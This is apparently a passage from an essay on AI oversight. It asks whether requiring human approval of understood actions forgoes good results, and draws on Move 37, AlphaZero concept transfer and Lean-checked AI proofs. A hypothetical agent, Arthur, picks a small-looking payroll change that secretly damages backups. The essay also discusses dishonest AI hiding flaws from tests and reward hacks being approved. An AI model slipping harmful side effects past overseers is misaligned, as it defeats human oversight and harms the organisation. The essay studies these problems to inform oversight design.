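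These are good results for a fairly small loss of capability. But "unknown" here covers only gaps in the information the monitor was designed to track. The monitor can detect that a file's history is incomplete because its designers decided to track where files come from, but it can't detect that they forgot to track a whole category of effects, such as damage to backups.

In the payroll case, the outcome depends on how the company sorts Arthur's options. If it sorts them by expected effects, the migration counts as high-stakes and goes to the staff, who would approve it. The configuration change looks small and reversible, so Arthur can make it without asking. He prefers this change because its visible value is 90, but the company ends up with −10.

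The company could instead require approval for any change to the live payroll database, whatever its expected effects. The staff would see the configuration change and might refuse it because they couldn't tell why it would help. If they did, Arthur would carry out the migration and earn the full 80. This rule works even if nobody knows about the backups, but it also sends every restart and index rebuild to the staff. If there are hundreds of those, the staff may have started approving prompts without reading them by the time the configuration change arrives.

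## Move 37 and machine-checked proofs: good results nobody understood at first

If the payroll staff refuse a harmless configuration change because they can't tell why it would help, the company loses 10 points, but that number is invented. Real cases in which an AI did something good that experts couldn't follow at the time are better evidence of the benefits the rule would forgo. The clearest are a move in a game of Go and the mathematical proofs AI systems produced in 2026.

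### A move that looked like a mistake

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators took it for a mistake. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

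AlphaGo first learned from human games which moves were plausible. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. Google estimated the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000.

If a Go professional had been required to approve or reject each of AlphaGo's moves according to how well they expected it to work, then judging by the commentators' reaction, they would have rated Move 37 poorly, and AlphaGo would have played something more ordinary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous the move was. An explanation would hardly have helped, because AlphaGo could have reported its estimated chance of winning and the continuations it expected, but nobody can check by hand every way a game might go over the next hundred moves. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would play a move this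 rare with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

Google put the odds of Lee's most famous move of the match, his 78th in the fourth game, at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37. It led to his only win. If Lee had needed approval from a panel of professionals who allowed only moves they could follow, they might have stopped him too, so the rule could also prevent good results if it applied to exceptional people.

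Move 37 was safe even though nobody understood it. The rules of Go define winning completely, and a strange move can't make a lost position count as a win. A stone on the board can't damage anything outside the game. AlphaGo could also try unfamiliar strategies against itself as often as necessary, because a bad one would only lose a practice game. An administrator who sees an unfamiliar change speed up payroll has none of these assurances, because "payroll runs fast" leaves out most of what the company wants from its database.

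### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Experts recognised Move 37 as brilliant after the game, so the rule may exclude fewer good actions as people learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested how much the best human players could learn from a machine. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess without seeing any human games. The researchers searched it for ideas that human players didn't have.

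AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. They treated each simple pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred continuation as a candidate concept.

They then tested whether a weaker player could learn each concept. The weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on the others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

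Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any description of the ideas behind them, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
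| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, Black pushed a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's new position leaves Black's king slightly exposed, so the detour helps White even though it looks pointless. A few moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which together are normally worth much less. After this sacrifice, White stands better if the pawn has moved but has a losing position if it hasn't.

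These results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues describe them as only a proof of concept because so few people took part. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves, and the study had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that an AI student had already learned.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for another model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. People might still be able to learn what the deeper layers compute, but they would probably need ideas they don't yet have.

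The grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero's solutions, because chess has an exact definition of winning and AlphaZero wins more often than people do. An overseer who learned the same way from an AI that hacks its reward would learn to approve the hacks. If the payroll staff studied Arthur's choices until they could predict them, they would come to see the configuration change as the obvious choice.

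### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, people can now accept a result before anyone understands why it is true. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A proof can pass however strange or long it is. In November 2026, Anthropic's models proved a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading the code at one line per second without stopping would take about 200 days.

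The Unique Games Conjecture states, roughly, that a certain problem in which many constraints must hold at once can be extremely hard to solve, even if a poor approximate solution is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with many other results. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of these proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent many years working towards a proof of the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and described its central construction as "alien craziness". But the proof had a Lean certificate, so mathematicians could accept the theorem while still trying to understand the proof.

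People were quicker to understand an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced the proof in early November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted that he hadn't yet understood it, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had already gone through it and understood it. Four researchers had also written an exposition for people who wanted to learn the proof.

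Aaronson had also blogged in 2019 about an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture, but that proof turned out to contain a fallacy. So a proof people can read isn't necessarily more reliable than one they can't read but a computer has checked.

Mathematicians can also build on a theorem whose proof they don't understand. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to buying a part off the shelf. Once a theorem is in a shared Lean library, anyone can use it with full confidence, because Lean checks both the proof and whether they apply the theorem correctly.

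### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker fits the most lenient reading of the rule, in which the overseer only has to see that a result is good. That reading usually permits reward hacks. A proof is an exception because the theorem's statement covers everything the proof has to achieve.

People therefore still have to understand the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", which include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

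That mistake would at least make a proof impossible. A true statement that isn't the one people wanted can mislead them more easily. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who heard only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume its main theorem had been checked.

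Some statements are also too long to check easily. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the strangest groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it, since a garbled version would probably be false.

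The check doesn't cover anything outside the theorem either. Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and he or she ran it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. AI-generated code can in theory delete all of a user's files, even if the proof it contains is correct. Publishing a correct proof can also do harm. If an AI proved that a certain method factors large numbers quickly, the proof could help criminals read encrypted messages.

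People may also misjudge what follows from a theorem. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy, where quantum computers far outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one type of advantage, which he and Ambainis had already expected not to exist. The theorem does not affect the best-known quantum method for factoring numbers.

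Move 37 and the Lean proofs were acceptable without understanding because people had written down everything that counted as success, and a computer could check whether the AI had achieved it. Hassabis describes a new way of multiplying matrices as the "Move 37 moment" of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent. Anyone can confirm such a method by working through the algebra. Many other tasks meet this condition only partly. For example, DeepMind has been testing AlphaEvolve on making data centres more efficient. A schedule that saves energy might delay an urgent job, and people have to think of that possibility before they can measure it.

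Similarly, a Lean proof that the configuration change speeds up payroll wouldn't show that the change leaves the backups intact unless someone had thought to include that in the theorem.

### An overseer who is always a step behind

Most decisions have no complete definition of success, so an overseer who approves only actions it understands will refuse some good ones. Christiano argues that this loss may never go away. Suppose an action X works well for reasons that are hard to discover. The overseer can't find those reasons, so the AI can't take X. Strengthening the overseer may not fix this, because if the reasons are complicated, the overseer may not understand them until the AI has become much more capable. By then the AI can find a more sophisticated action Y that the overseer can't understand, so the overseer still refuses the best action available.

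The same problem arises with knowledge that the AI can't turn into an argument, such as the pattern Arthur uses to recognize that a disk is failing. If the overseer can't make the same prediction, training gives the AI no incentive to use that knowledge for the overseer's benefit.

Even a slightly weaker overseer can reduce an AI's performance. To find interesting chess positions, Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart and picked positions in which they chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. If the weaker version could veto every move it wouldn't have chosen, the stronger version would lose all of its advantage. It would keep some of that advantage if the weaker version could revise its choice after seeing the expected continuation.

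A delay matters more when there are competitors. A company without rivals might get the benefit of X a year late, but if a rival uses X immediately, the company could lose its customers in the meantime. However, the rival's AI also takes the unfamiliar actions that turn out badly. So Christiano's argument is strongest where most unfamiliar actions turn out well, or where the damage from the bad ones appears only after the rival has won.

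### Judging a plan and producing one

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he argued that people can't check any AI output powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI, for instance by preventing anyone else from building it. Such an output would work because the AI knew something about the world that people didn't, so people couldn't work out all its results. If people could foresee every effect of an AI's plans in a field, he argued, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

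Christiano replied that in almost every area of research and development, judging a proposal is much easier than producing it. An engineer who could never have invented a better battery can still charge it a thousand times and measure its remaining capacity. Christiano also rejected the idea that everything depends on one decisive output, because AI systems could make many smaller contributions, for example to AI safety research, that people could judge as they came.

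Plenty of evidence supports this reply. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can confirm the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. The grandmasters solved only a quarter of AlphaZero's puzzles at first, yet they appreciated its solutions when they saw them. One called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

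But a plan's intended benefit can be easier to check than its side effects. One fast payroll run is good evidence that the configuration change speeds up payroll, but no single test can confirm that it does no damage. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for a plan's side effects than for its intended benefit.

An AI can also produce things that are unusually hard to check. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. An overseer could accept only programs simple enough to check, but would then reject some useful ones. The legibility tax on AI-written maths solutions is a similar trade-off.

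Without the Lean version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, even an expert like Moshkovitz might have needed months to decide whether the paper was right. Three of OpenAI's papers that had no Lean code were retracted because of a sign error, but only after their release. If an AI acts on a live computer system instead, the action may already have done its damage by the time somebody finds the mistake.

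Checking is hardest when the AI is trying to get something harmful past the overseer. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of exposing an accidental flaw in a battery, but a dishonest AI could look for a flaw that those tests would miss, such as one that appears only after the two-thousandth charge. Christiano's examples of informed oversight include a string of digits that an overseer can't tell from an honest one. His reply to Yudkowsky is convincing for most useful work but weaker for deliberately hidden harm, which Yudkowsky worries about most.

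### Which losses shrink

The rule only delays some benefits, because people learn. Once overseers understand why a type of action works, they can approve it in future, just as the grandmasters began to find some of AlphaZero's moves themselves. Mathematicians can also add definitions to Lean's shared library, which lets them state and check more theorems whose proofs they don't understand.

Suppose payroll runs monthly and an engineer needs three months to establish whether the configuration change is harmless. If it is harmless and the company loses 10 points each month while it waits, it loses 30 points in total. If the change damages the backups, the engineer may discover this in those three months by trying it on a copy and attempting to restore the data. The company then avoids a loss of 90 points.

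Waiting until people understand an action doesn't help if the opportunity passes first. AlphaGo had to move before its time ran out, so approval after the match would have been too late. An AI defending a network during an attack also has to act quickly. And people may never learn to recognise some of the patterns an AI uses. The overseer then has to rely on the AI's track record or keep giving up the benefit of actions that depend on those patterns.

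Even if people could understand every new idea, they might not have time to learn them all. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and a month later Aaronson wondered when, if ever, he and his colleagues would have time to digest the results AI was producing. If AI systems find 100 useful ideas a month and people can absorb 20, the backlog grows by 80 every month. Other AI systems could help people learn faster, but the backlog will keep growing unless people learn ideas as fast as AI finds them.
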